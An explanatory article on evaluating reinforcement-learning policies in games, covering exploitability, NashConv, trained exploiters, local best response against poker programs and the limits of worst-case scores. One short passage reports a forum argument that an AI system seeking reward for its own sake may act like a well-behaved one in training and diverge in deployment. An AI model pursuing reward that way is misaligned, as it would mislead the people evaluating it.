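# Measuring whether a learned policy is general or defensive: exploitability, cross-play and transfer

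## What it means for learned behaviour to be general or defensive

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The agent might be a poker program, a simulated cook in a video-game kitchen or a language model that operates a computer. Developers train many policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A policy that learns to earn a lot of reward may be broadly competent, or it may have adapted narrowly to the opponents, partners and surroundings it encountered in training. Both kinds of policy can earn the same reward, and researchers in game theory and machine learning have built several measures to tell them apart.

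### Rewards, games and equilibria

Researchers treat an environment with more than one agent as a game. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. In general-sum games, all sides can gain or lose together, as colleagues and trading partners do. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for research on games, points out that learning is hard in both kinds because an agent's reward depends on the policies of all the other players as well as its own, so it cannot maximise that reward in isolation.

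Suppose Anna and Beth play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and Beth always plays rock. Anna's best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against given fixed policies of the other players, is to always play paper. She wins every round until Beth notices and switches to scissors, after which Anna loses every round. Now suppose both players pick at random, with equal chances for the three moves. Neither can gain by changing her policy while the other keeps hers, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium. A player who picks this way breaks even on average against any opponent. She therefore only breaks even against a Beth who always plays rock, when she could win every round by playing paper.

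This kind of safety is specific to two-player zero-sum games. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a Nash equilibrium policy in these games also has the best worst case, so a player who follows one and takes both seats in turn cannot lose on average. A Nash equilibrium policy in a general-sum game has no such guarantee. If the sisters are walking towards each other down a narrow corridor, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide, even though each is following an equilibrium policy.

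Many game-playing systems learn by self-play, in which a policy trains against or with copies of itself. Self-play supplies unlimited opponents at the learner's own level and has contributed to several famous successes, but it does not always lead to better play. Schmid shows that when each new policy is a best response to the opponent's last one, the sequence can cycle indefinitely. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock replaces scissors, so each policy beats the one before it but is still easy to beat.

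### Why a training score is weak evidence

A training score measures how well a policy does with the other agents and in the environment it trained with. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, researchers normally train on one set of examples and test on another. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complained that much reinforcement learning research did not separate training from testing in this way. Popular benchmarks, including a suite of Atari video games, tested a policy in exactly the same environment it had trained in. A high score on such a benchmark does not show whether the policy has learned to play the game or only memorised one level.

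Training alongside other agents adds a second problem. The simplest way to train several agents together is to have each one treat the others as part of its environment. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that policies trained this way can overfit to one another, meaning that they come to depend on the particular habits of the agents around them. Suppose Anna has only ever played rock-paper-scissors against Beth, who tends to play scissors after a loss. Anna's winnings then reflect how well she knows Beth, and we can't distinguish this from skill at the game by looking at her total.

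Self-play scores have another defect in zero-sum games. If a policy plays a copy of itself and the two take each seat equally often, it scores zero on average, however skilled it is.

People who study the motives of AI systems have a similar worry. According to the forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, systems that behave almost identically in training can produce very different outcomes in deployment. For example, a system that seeks reward for its own sake and one with a set of habits tuned to the training tasks may act alike until circumstances change.

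### General behaviour, caution and patching

General behaviour does well with opponents, partners and environments not met in training, including by taking available gains. Defensive behaviour avoids losses without this broader competence. The two forms of defensive behaviour are caution and patching.

A cautious policy gives up possible gains to guarantee a minimum average result. This minimum is called the security value, the least the policy can earn on average whatever the other players do. Schmid gives the example of a chess player who cares only about capturing pieces. One move wins a pawn whatever the reply. Another wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one of them. The cautious player takes the pawn, even against an opponent who would never find the reply that wins the queen.

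Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) explain in *AlphaExploitem* that the leading poker programs approximate a Nash equilibrium and treat every hand as an independent encounter. Their decisions depend only on the cards and bets of the current hand, so an opponent who folds too often all evening meets the same play in the last hand as in the first. The program is safe, but it misses the extra winnings it could collect by adapting to this opponent.

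Such restraint makes sense because a best response earns more against the opponent it fits, but can become highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong (*StratFormer*, 2026). Anna's all-paper policy had this weakness. However, Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, study methods that exploit weak opponents while still guaranteeing, on average, at least what equilibrium play would secure. When a game is too large to solve for an equilibrium, they use a lower guarantee, based on the worst case of the player's existing approximate policy.

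A policy with a high worst-case payoff may be cautious, or it may protect itself and also exploit weak opponents' mistakes. Distinguishing the two requires tests against weak opponents rather than the most dangerous ones, because the cautious policy misses potential gains only against weak opponents.

A fix for one weakness may not protect a policy against others. Suppose Anna keeps losing to Beth's scissors at rock-paper-scissors, notices that Beth plays scissors after two rocks in a row, and learns to play rock at that point. She stops losing to Beth, but the rule doesn't help her against a player with different habits. It may even make her lose, since a player who spots it can play paper at the right moment. Similarly, when developers find an opponent that beats their policy, the natural remedy is to add it to the training and continue until the losses stop. The policy may then cope with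 the whole family of attacks that opponent belonged to, or only with that opponent. Rerunning the old attack gives the same result in both cases, so testers need a new attack to tell them apart.

To count as general, a policy needs a good test score as well as steady performance. A policy that acts at random will do about as badly in new environments as it did in training, so Kirk and colleagues warn against judging by the gap between training and test scores alone.

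"General" and "defensive" are working terms, as the literature has no settled pair for the distinction. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed related terms and found that authors use robustness, generalisation and transferability for quite different things. A policy that tolerates random noise may fail when a partner follows an unfamiliar convention, so one author could fairly call it robust and another fragile. They propose stating what changes, when it changes, what adaptation the test allows and what counts as success. Kirk and colleagues likewise describe generalisation as a class of problems, and suspect that improving it in some settings could harm it in others. Calling a policy general therefore means little without saying which unfamiliar opponents or environments it can handle.

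### What a test can vary

A test can change the opponent, the partner or the environment. The experiments in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) change the opponent. Each policy plays first against its training opponents and then, in a held-out evaluation, against a set that includes none of them. A held-out evaluation is not always possible. In one environment, a football exercise, the game's built-in AI controls all the opponents at a single difficulty setting, so there was no natural way to divide them into training and test sets. The experimenters tested policies there only against the training opponents.

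When the partner changes, the policy must work towards a shared goal with a teammate whose habits are new to it. When the environment changes, the map, level, physics or task is new. The three kinds of change are nearly equivalent mathematically. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that each combination of fixed co-players amounts to a distinct environment with its own dynamics and rewards. The three still differ greatly in practice, because an opponent may search for weaknesses, a partner wants the joint effort to succeed but may expect a different way of going about it, and a new maze has no aims.

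Test opponents can be unfamiliar to different degrees. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its computer opponents by combining settings, such as whether they shoot, whom they target and how far away they start, which gives 189 configurations. The paper notes that an opponent in the test may differ from one in training by a single setting, so a good score there is evidence only about new combinations of familiar settings.

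### Averages and worst cases

A test with many opponents, partners or environments yields many scores, which testers usually summarise as an average or a worst case. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally reported the average, while game theorists studying games with hidden information often report the worst case. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that neither is generally sufficient alone. They contrast an agent's average return with its robustness against a "nemesis", an opponent whose only goal is to minimise that return.

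Worst-case performance can fail to distinguish a strong policy from a weak one. Schmid imagines a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play, and another program that always resigns. Both lose in the worst case, though the first is clearly better. An average over many opponents separates them, but it depends, sometimes heavily, on which opponents are in the pool. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a pool with many copies of B will make A look like the best of the three.

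Villin and colleagues use two versions of the worst case. One is a policy's lowest score in any scenario, which suits settings such as surgery, where falling below some threshold would be a disaster. The other is its largest best-response regret, the gap between what the policy earns with a given partner and the most that any policy could earn with that partner. Every policy scores badly with a teammate who never moves, so the lowest score may reflect little more than that teammate's presence, whereas regret measures only the part of the shortfall that a better policy could have avoided.

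Each of the main measures of generality pairs something to vary with a way of summarising.

| Measure | What varies | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability and NashConv: what players could gain by switching to a best response | The opponent, over every possible policy | Worst case, by exact calculation |
| Exploiters: attacking policies that developers train or program to beat one frozen policy | The opponent, over the attacks that the search finds | Worst case, by estimate |
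| A fresh attack after the policy has received a defence | The opponent, with attacks that the defence did not anticipate | Worst case, by estimate |
| Cross-play: policies from separate training runs, tested together | The partner | Usually the average |
| Ad hoc teamwork scores: cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, artificial or human | The partner | Usually the average, sometimes the lowest score or the largest regret |
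| Hidden contests: the agents under test (the focal population) among unfamiliar agents (the background population) | Opponents and partners, sometimes the environment too | Usually the average |
| Transfer: the change that training brings about in performance on other tasks | The environment or the task | Usually the average |

In social dilemmas, which are general-sum games where each player is tempted to act selfishly although all would do better by cooperating, the same agent can be an opponent in one round and a partner in the next. A policy that treats everyone as a threat may keep its guaranteed minimum return but lose most of the gains from cooperation. Worst-case results are much more common for opponents than for partners. Villin and colleagues observe that most earlier work on ad hoc teamwork assumed a particular distribution of teammates and so could guarantee little about performance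 with the worst ones.

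## Calculating worst-case loss exactly

If a game is small enough for a computer to go through every position, researchers can calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent would win from a policy. The result covers every possible opponent, which no test against a finite pool can do. However, the calculation takes too much computing power for most of the games people care about, and a policy with the best possible score may still be cautious.

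### NashConv and exploitability

Let $\pi$ stand for a profile, meaning one policy for each player, and let $u_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s average payoff when everyone follows it. Now hold the other players' policies fixed and replace player $i$'s policy with a best response. The improvement is player $i$'s gain from deviating:

$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ means the policies of everyone except player $i$. The gain is never negative, since a player can always keep the old policy. In their description of the OpenSpiel library, Lanctot and colleagues add up these gains to get NashConv, then divide by the number of players, $n$, to get exploitability:

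$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi) \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}$$

Both are zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel out of the sum, leaving the amount a best response would earn against each policy. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes exploitability as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. Each policy contributes separately to the sum, so researchers can also score a single policy by how far its worst-case result falls below what equilibrium play would earn from the same seat.

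Papers use these names inconsistently. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, use "exploitability" for the average, as does *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026). Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *Finding Nash equilibria by minimizing approximate exploitability with learned best responses*, use both "exploitability" and "NashConv" for the sum. Rudolph and colleagues divide by two in their definition but omit the division from the formula in their software appendix. With two players, one paper can therefore report twice the exploitability that another reports for the same pair of policies.

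### A tie can hide a bad policy

Suppose Anna and Beth play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. "Random" means choosing each move a third of the time.

| Anna plays | Beth plays | Anna's gain from deviating | Beth's gain from deviating | NashConv | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rock | Paper | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rock | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
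| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both players always play rock, they tie every round, but either could win every round by switching to paper. If Beth switches, she wins every round, but NashConv stays at 2 because always playing paper is as easy to beat as always playing rock.

If Anna always plays rock and Beth plays randomly, Anna breaks even, as any policy does against random play. A developer who tested Anna's policy only against this equilibrium player would see the same score that a perfect policy gets, and couldn't tell whether Anna's policy is sound. NashConv reveals the flaw because it includes what Beth could earn by changing her policy.

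Because exploitability is an average, one player in a two-player profile with exploitability $\epsilon$ may be able to gain as much as $2\epsilon$ by switching alone. In the same example, exploitability is 0.5, but Beth could gain 1.

### How to compute a best response

The maximum is the difficult part of the formula because it ranges over every policy a player could follow. In games with hidden information, the best-responding player knows the opponent's policy but not the opponent's cards. The calculation therefore works with information sets, which are groups of positions that a player cannot tell apart given everything she has seen and done.

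Kuhn poker is a very small version of poker with a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and either may then bet one more chip. Suppose Beth holds the queen and Anna bets. Anna may hold the jack or the king. These two positions form one of Beth's information sets, so she must choose the same action in both.

If Anna always bets with a king and bets half the time with a jack, we can find Beth's best response as follows:

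1. Weight each position by the probability that the deal and Anna's policy lead to it, ignoring Beth's own choices. Given Beth's queen, Anna holds the king half the time and always bets with it, for a weight of 1/2. She holds the jack half the time and bets with it half the time, for a weight of 1/4.
2. For each of Beth's actions, multiply the payoff in each position by the weight and add up the results. Folding loses one chip in both positions, for a total of −3/4. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, for a total of −1/2.
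3. Keep the action with the higher total, here calling, and record that total as the value of the information set.
4. Move back to any earlier decisions and repeat, using the recorded values in place of the play that follows.

Beth acts only once in a hand of Kuhn poker, but Anna must act again if she checks (passes without betting) and Beth then bets. The algorithm finds Anna's best response by solving this later decision first, then using its value to compare checking with betting at the start.

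This is dynamic programming, a method that solves each small problem once and reuses the answer. It relies on perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they have seen or done, so only one sequence of a player's own decisions leads to each of her information sets. An alternative is to compare whole policies without randomness, but each additional information set with two actions doubles their number. Beth has six such sets in Kuhn poker, which gives 2⁶ = 64 policies. Leal (2026) ran both methods on six tiny games and got identical answers in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*.

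Dynamic programming still has to visit every information set and account for the positions inside it. This is easy in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, which has 936 information sets. Dou Dizhu, a popular Chinese card game for three players, has at least 10⁵³, and Fan and Farina report that each contains about 10²³ positions on average. No computer could go through them all, so in games of this size researchers train an attacker to approximate the best response, or simply play policies against each other. *NashPG* (2025), for example, uses both methods in its largest games, with 1,024 head-to-head games against each competing method.

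### Exact scores for larger games

Until recently, researchers who wanted exact exploitability scores mostly used Leduc Hold'em or similar games. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games test the wrong skill. In Leduc, a learner visits the same few hundred information sets repeatedly and succeeds by getting the probabilities at each one nearly perfect. In a large game, it will meet most information sets for the first time after training, so its policy must play well in situations it has never seen. A low exploitability score in a large game is therefore much better evidence of general competence.

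They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability for five games with about 6,400 to 29,000 times as many information sets as Leduc. One is Liar's Dice, in which players see only some of the dice and make increasingly bold claims about all of them. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on nine-cell boards with the opponent's pieces hidden. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In the "abrupt" version of each game, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

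| Game | Positions | Information sets | First player's average payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

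The software stores each policy in a form about a thousand times smaller than the full tree of possible games, and computes payoffs when needed instead of storing them in memory. Computing a best response took 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core machine. OpenSpiel's standard routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

The team used these scores to test a common belief about training. Ordinary self-play can cycle in games with hidden information, so many researchers assumed that a learner needs special game-theoretic machinery to become hard to exploit. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that generic policy gradient methods would do at least as well if someone tuned them properly. These methods make an action more likely when it earned more than expected, limit the size of each change, and add a bonus for keeping the policy random. They compared three of them, called PPO,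 PPG and MMD, with four specialised methods:

- NFSP trains best responses to the average of the opponent's past policies.
- PSRO builds up a collection of policies, and trains each new one as a best response to an equilibrium mixture of those already in it.
- ESCHER estimates how much better each action would have done at each information set, and shifts play towards the actions it regrets not taking.
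- R-NaD pulls the policy towards a reference policy and updates that reference from time to time.

For each of the seven methods and five games, the team tried 50 combinations of training settings with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best combinations for each method and game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs, so that a method would not get credit for a lucky run during tuning. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole experiment used over 345,000 hours of processor time.

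None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, PSRO succeeded only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. Results were similar in head-to-head play.

The gap was sometimes very large. In these games, an exploitability of 1 means a worst-case opponent wins every game from both seats. Across the 50 combinations of settings, PSRO's median exploitability was above 0.98 in all four board games, and only about the least exploitable tenth scored below a cutoff of 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. MMD reached about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The MMD figures come from a separate check with approximate best responses, which can miss some weaknesses, but the difference is too big for missed weaknesses to explain much of it.

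Even so, MMD was quite exploitable. A score of 0.20 means that a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.2 per game. A solver that stores separate probabilities for every information set, instead of using a neural network, reduced exploitability to 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games.

Too small a bonus for randomness is one likely reason earlier researchers got such poor results from generic methods. The best values in this experiment were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set the bonus to 0.01 or less by default. Those defaults suit tasks with a single agent, where randomness is mostly a way to explore. But in a game like rock-paper-scissors, a policy that stops being random becomes as exploitable as possible.

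Rudolph and colleagues don't consider the question settled, because four of the five games resemble each other, they left dozens of variants of the specialised methods untested, and all the methods seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps. Later work has mostly strengthened their case. Fan and Farina tuned policy gradient baselines that beat the 2025 results. They also introduced VRPO, which judges an action by averaging over the moves that might follow it, so it depends less on which move happened to come next. In three of the games, VRPO lowered exact exploitability further, by more than 15%. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, accept that well-tuned policy gradient methods find excellent policies when simulation takes little compute, and aim their own method at cases where it takes a lot.

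### What zero exploitability leaves open

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability is guaranteed not to lose on average only if it plays each seat half the time. The first player in nine-cell Dark Hex can force a win, so even a perfect policy loses every game against a perfect opponent when it moves second. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both players use equilibrium strategies.

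Policies with the same guarantee against losses can differ in how much they win. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria in which the first player bluffs with the jack between zero and a third of the time. Leal trained policies by self-play with a penalty for straying from a chosen reference policy, and found that the choice of reference determined which equilibrium the training reached. Nine equilibria selected this way all earned about −1/18 per hand against a best-responding opponent, differing by at most 0.00014. Against fixed weak opponents, earnings depended on the equilibrium. For example, they rose steadily with the amount of bluffing when the opponent folded too often.

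Suppose Beth plays her equilibrium policy, except that she folds to every bet, even when she holds the king. If Anna plays the equilibrium in which she never bluffs with the jack, she loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, the same as against perfect play. If she plays the equilibrium in which she bluffs with the jack a third of the time, she wins 1/9 of a chip per hand. An exploitability score can't distinguish these two policies because they have the same worst case.

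An equilibrium player does not profit from every mistake an opponent makes. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Best of Both Worlds*, using a version of Kuhn poker that treats both players equally. One of their weak opponents followed the equilibrium except that it always bet with a jack. A player using the min-max policy, which minimises the worst-case loss and is an equilibrium policy in these games, made no profit from this opponent. The equilibrium already includes some bluffing with the jack, and a player in equilibrium mixes two actions only if they earn the same against the other player's equilibrium policy. Bluffing every time therefore loses nothing until the other player adapts. The min-max player did make money from a second opponent, who bet or called only with a queen or king, but less than the maximum possible.

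Müller and colleagues also built a hybrid that does adapt. At first it almost always follows the min-max policy, with a small weight on a learning algorithm that looks for a more profitable strategy. Whenever the results suggest that the min-max policy is missing a lot of profit, the hybrid restarts the learner with double the weight. In a game that treats both players equally, the hybrid's expected loss stays below a fixed amount however long the match lasts, while its winnings from a consistently exploitable opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner on its own could lose an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

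In matches of 1,000 hands against the two weak opponents, the hybrid at first earned about as much as the min-max policy, then learned to exploit them almost as well as possible. However, its guarantee requires the min-max policy to use every action at least occasionally. That is not true in Kuhn poker, so the experimenters restricted the learner to the actions that the min-max policy does use. The hybrid might therefore miss a profitable response that the min-max policy never uses.

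The hybrid also shows that exploitability is an incomplete measure of general behaviour. The usual calculation for a single hand measures how much a fixed policy can lose, so it leaves out any learning about the opponent from one hand to the next.

### More players and several equilibria

Equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so if Anna follows one and Beth follows another, their policies still form an equilibrium. With more players, or outside zero-sum games, neither interchangeability nor the worst-case guarantee holds in general. Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium* that an equilibrium policy can then earn arbitrarily little if the other players act irrationally or follow a different equilibrium.

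He illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers, Anna and Beth, head towards a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. Anna going straight while Beth swerves is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, so NashConv is zero in both cases. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours her, they crash and NashConv is 18.

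The maximin policy, which has the highest security value, is to always swerve, and it guarantees at least −1. If both drivers follow it, NashConv is 2, because each could gain 1 by going straight. NashConv in a general-sum game therefore measures a combination of policies and doesn't give an individual policy a score that would still hold with different players. A combination can also have a perfect NashConv of zero without being a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores zero, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

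Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers swerve 90% of the time. Each then expects −0.1, but a driver who follows this policy against someone who always goes straight expects −1.9, which is worse than the maximin guarantee. Ganzfried proposes a compromise, in which a player assumes that with some probability the opponent will try to hurt her, and will otherwise act in his own interest. Under this assumption, swerving 90% of the time remains an equilibrium strategy in Chicken as long as the probability of malice is at most 10%. Above that, she should always swerve. The method requires an estimate of this probability, which can't be derived from the rules of the game.

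With three or more players, even in zero-sum games, NashConv can miss losses caused by opponents changing their play together, because it measures only what each player could gain by switching alone. In Dou Dizhu, two players called the Peasants team up against a third, the Landlord. A Landlord's policy could belong to a profile with zero NashConv and still lose heavily if both Peasants changed their play together. Averaging the gains across players also obscures more as the number of players grows, since an exploitability of $\epsilon$ among $n$ players allows one of them to gain up to $n\epsilon$.

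Evaluating a given profile is no harder in principle with many players, because the algorithm still computes one best response at a time. Finding a profile with a score of zero is much harder. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that algorithms can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. For general-sum and multiplayer games the problem is PPAD-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems of this kind. Exact algorithms exist for these games but do not scale to large ones, and the methods that scale are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

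## Estimating worst-case loss with an attacker

When a game is too large for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly, they can estimate it by freezing the policy and looking for an opponent, called an exploiter, that earns as much as possible against it. Because the frozen policy is part of the exploiter's environment, finding the exploiter is a single-agent problem that researchers can tackle with any search or reinforcement learning method.

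Suppose Anna's exploiter plays poker against Beth's frozen policy, taking each seat equally often, and wins an average of three chips a hand. The best response to Beth's policy must win at least as much, because Anna's exploiter is one of the policies it has to match or beat. If $\alpha$ is Anna's exploiter and $\pi_B$ is Beth's policy, then

$$u_A(\alpha, \pi_B) \le \max_{\alpha'} u_A(\alpha', \pi_B)$$

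Anna's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the exploitability of Beth's policy, with a margin of error because she can play only a limited number of hands. She learns much less if her exploiter loses, because Beth's policy may be sound, or Anna's search may have been too short or in the wrong places. A failed attack is good evidence that a policy is sound only if the same attack reliably finds weaknesses in other policies that have them.

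### Local best response

Much of the early work on these attacks used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each hand starts with a fixed, forced bet from each player, the big blind from one and the small blind, half as large, from the other. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

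Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an attack called local best response, which needs no training. It does need to know how likely the frozen policy is to take each action with every hand it could hold. If Anna uses it against Beth, it works as follows:

1. At the start, Anna sees her own two cards, which leaves 1,225 possible hands for Beth. Anna treats them as equally likely.
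2. Whenever Beth acts, Anna multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that Beth's policy would take that action with it. She then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If Beth always raises with a pair of aces but only a tenth of the time with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely relative to the other hand as they were before.
3. When it is Anna's turn, she goes through every way the remaining public cards could fall and works out how often she would win if both players showed their cards.
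4. For each bet she is considering, she calculates how often Beth would fold, and how often she herself would win against the hands that Beth would keep.
5. She picks the action with the highest expected winnings, on the assumption that nobody bets again after this. If no action has positive expected winnings, she folds.

Suppose there are $P$ chips in the pot and Anna doesn't have to match a bet. If she bets $b$ chips, Beth folds with probability $f$, and Anna beats the hands that Beth keeps with probability $w$, then the bet is worth

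$$fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+b) - (1-w)b\big]$$

Suppose the pot is 10 chips and Anna would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is then worth 4 chips. If Beth would fold to a bet of 10 half the time, and Anna would win only 20% of the time when Beth calls, betting is worth 3 chips, so Anna checks. If Beth would fold 70% of the time and Anna's chance after a call is still 20%, betting is worth 5.8 chips, so Anna bluffs.

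The assumption that nobody bets again is usually false, but the lower bound is still valid. Anna plays legal poker without seeing Beth's cards, so her mistakes about later play can only reduce her winnings.

An attacker's mistakes can greatly reduce the loss it measures. Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against a poker policy that always calls, whatever its cards. The best response to this policy is to wait for all the public cards and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above half, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand with stacks of 200. Local best response earned only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it bet everything as soon as it became the favourite and sometimes fell behind when more cards appeared. It earned 49 when it had to call in the first two rounds. An attacker with fewer options can therefore find a larger weakness, because it has fewer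 chances to make this kind of mistake.

### Poker programs that looked equally good

In 2016, the leading programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition all worked by solving a much smaller version of the game. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and found an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game. During a match, they translated the real cards and bets into their nearest equivalents in the smaller game. Slumbot and Act1, the programs in second and third place, played each other to a margin of no more than 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which was too small to show statistically which was better.

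Local best response exposed huge weaknesses in both. The table gives its winnings under three settings, as reported by Lisý and Bowling and by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, who used the attack to test their own program in *DeepStack* (2017). "Four actions" means folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. A negative number means the attacker lost.

| Frozen policy | Fold or call only, all rounds | Four actions, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
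|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 | 750 |

Moravčík and colleagues say that Act1 was 1,300 less exploitable than Slumbot by this measure, despite their near tie. The gap depends on the attacker's settings: it is 1,423 with four actions and 718 if we compare the highest figure for each program. With all 56 bet sizes available from the first round, the order reverses, and the attack won 763 from Slumbot and 2,429 from Act1. Each number is only a lower bound, so we can't be sure which program was more exploitable. But both could lose more than 3,000 per hand, which we couldn't have inferred from their nearly even match.

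The programs had similar methods and similar weaknesses, so neither could exploit the other well. In their main results, Lisý and Bowling attributed most of the losses to how the programs grouped hands. The attack won over 4,700 against two versions of Hyperborean using only bet sizes that the program was designed to handle. Allowing other bet sizes raised its winnings by about 300 against one version and not at all against the other.

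The Full Cards program had the opposite weakness. It distinguished every possible hand but had solved the game for only the four actions in the table. An attacker limited to these actions lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response with the same actions would have won 90. Once the attacker could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. Full Cards was nearly unbeatable only in the game it had solved, which was slightly smaller than the game its opponents could play.

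DeepStack was designed to avoid both problems. It computes a new strategy at each decision from the actual cards and pot, instead of translating the situation into a small game, and uses a neural network to estimate what happens beyond the next few actions. In 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, it won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response lost to it in every setting, including those with the bet sizes that had exposed Full Cards. This failure is therefore more informative than the attacker's first failure against Full Cards, but it doesn't show that DeepStack had no comparable weakness. Moravčík and colleagues left open the possibility that a more sophisticated search would find one.

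### Why always folding scores so well

A player who always folds loses the big blind in half the hands and the small blind in the other half, an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An opponent who keeps betting wins this amount, which is the most any opponent can win. Always folding therefore has a higher security value than the leading competition programs, which could each lose at least four times as much.

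This policy gets a better exploitability score than the competition programs only because it never puts more chips at risk. It is not a better poker player, since it ignores its own cards, learns nothing about its opponent, and folds winning hands as readily as losing ones. The competition programs play for large pots, which lets them win more from weak players but also lets a well-informed attacker win more from them.

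The comparison is less of a problem when exploitability is near zero. A policy that always folds can't score below 750, so a program that scores 10 must be doing something more sophisticated. But when every policy is highly exploitable, as in most large games, a lower score may reflect smaller stakes rather than better decisions.

One remedy is to instead measure how much of the available profit a policy takes from weak opponents. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) ran a near-equilibrium policy against a badly trained one in Leduc poker. The near-equilibrium policy won, but earned only about 30% of what a best response would have earned.

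Murgoci and colleagues use the same measure to evaluate a poker agent that learns about its opponent from earlier hands. In Leduc, the agent won about 1 big blind per hand from the weak opponents it had trained with, twice as much as a version that had neither trained with them nor had access to earlier hands. In Kuhn poker, its average winnings against unfamiliar weak opponents seemed to stay flat during training, but its winnings as a share of what a best response would win rose steadily. Some opponents make such small mistakes that even perfect exploitation wins few chips, so improving against them barely changes the average number of chips won.

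### Learning the attack

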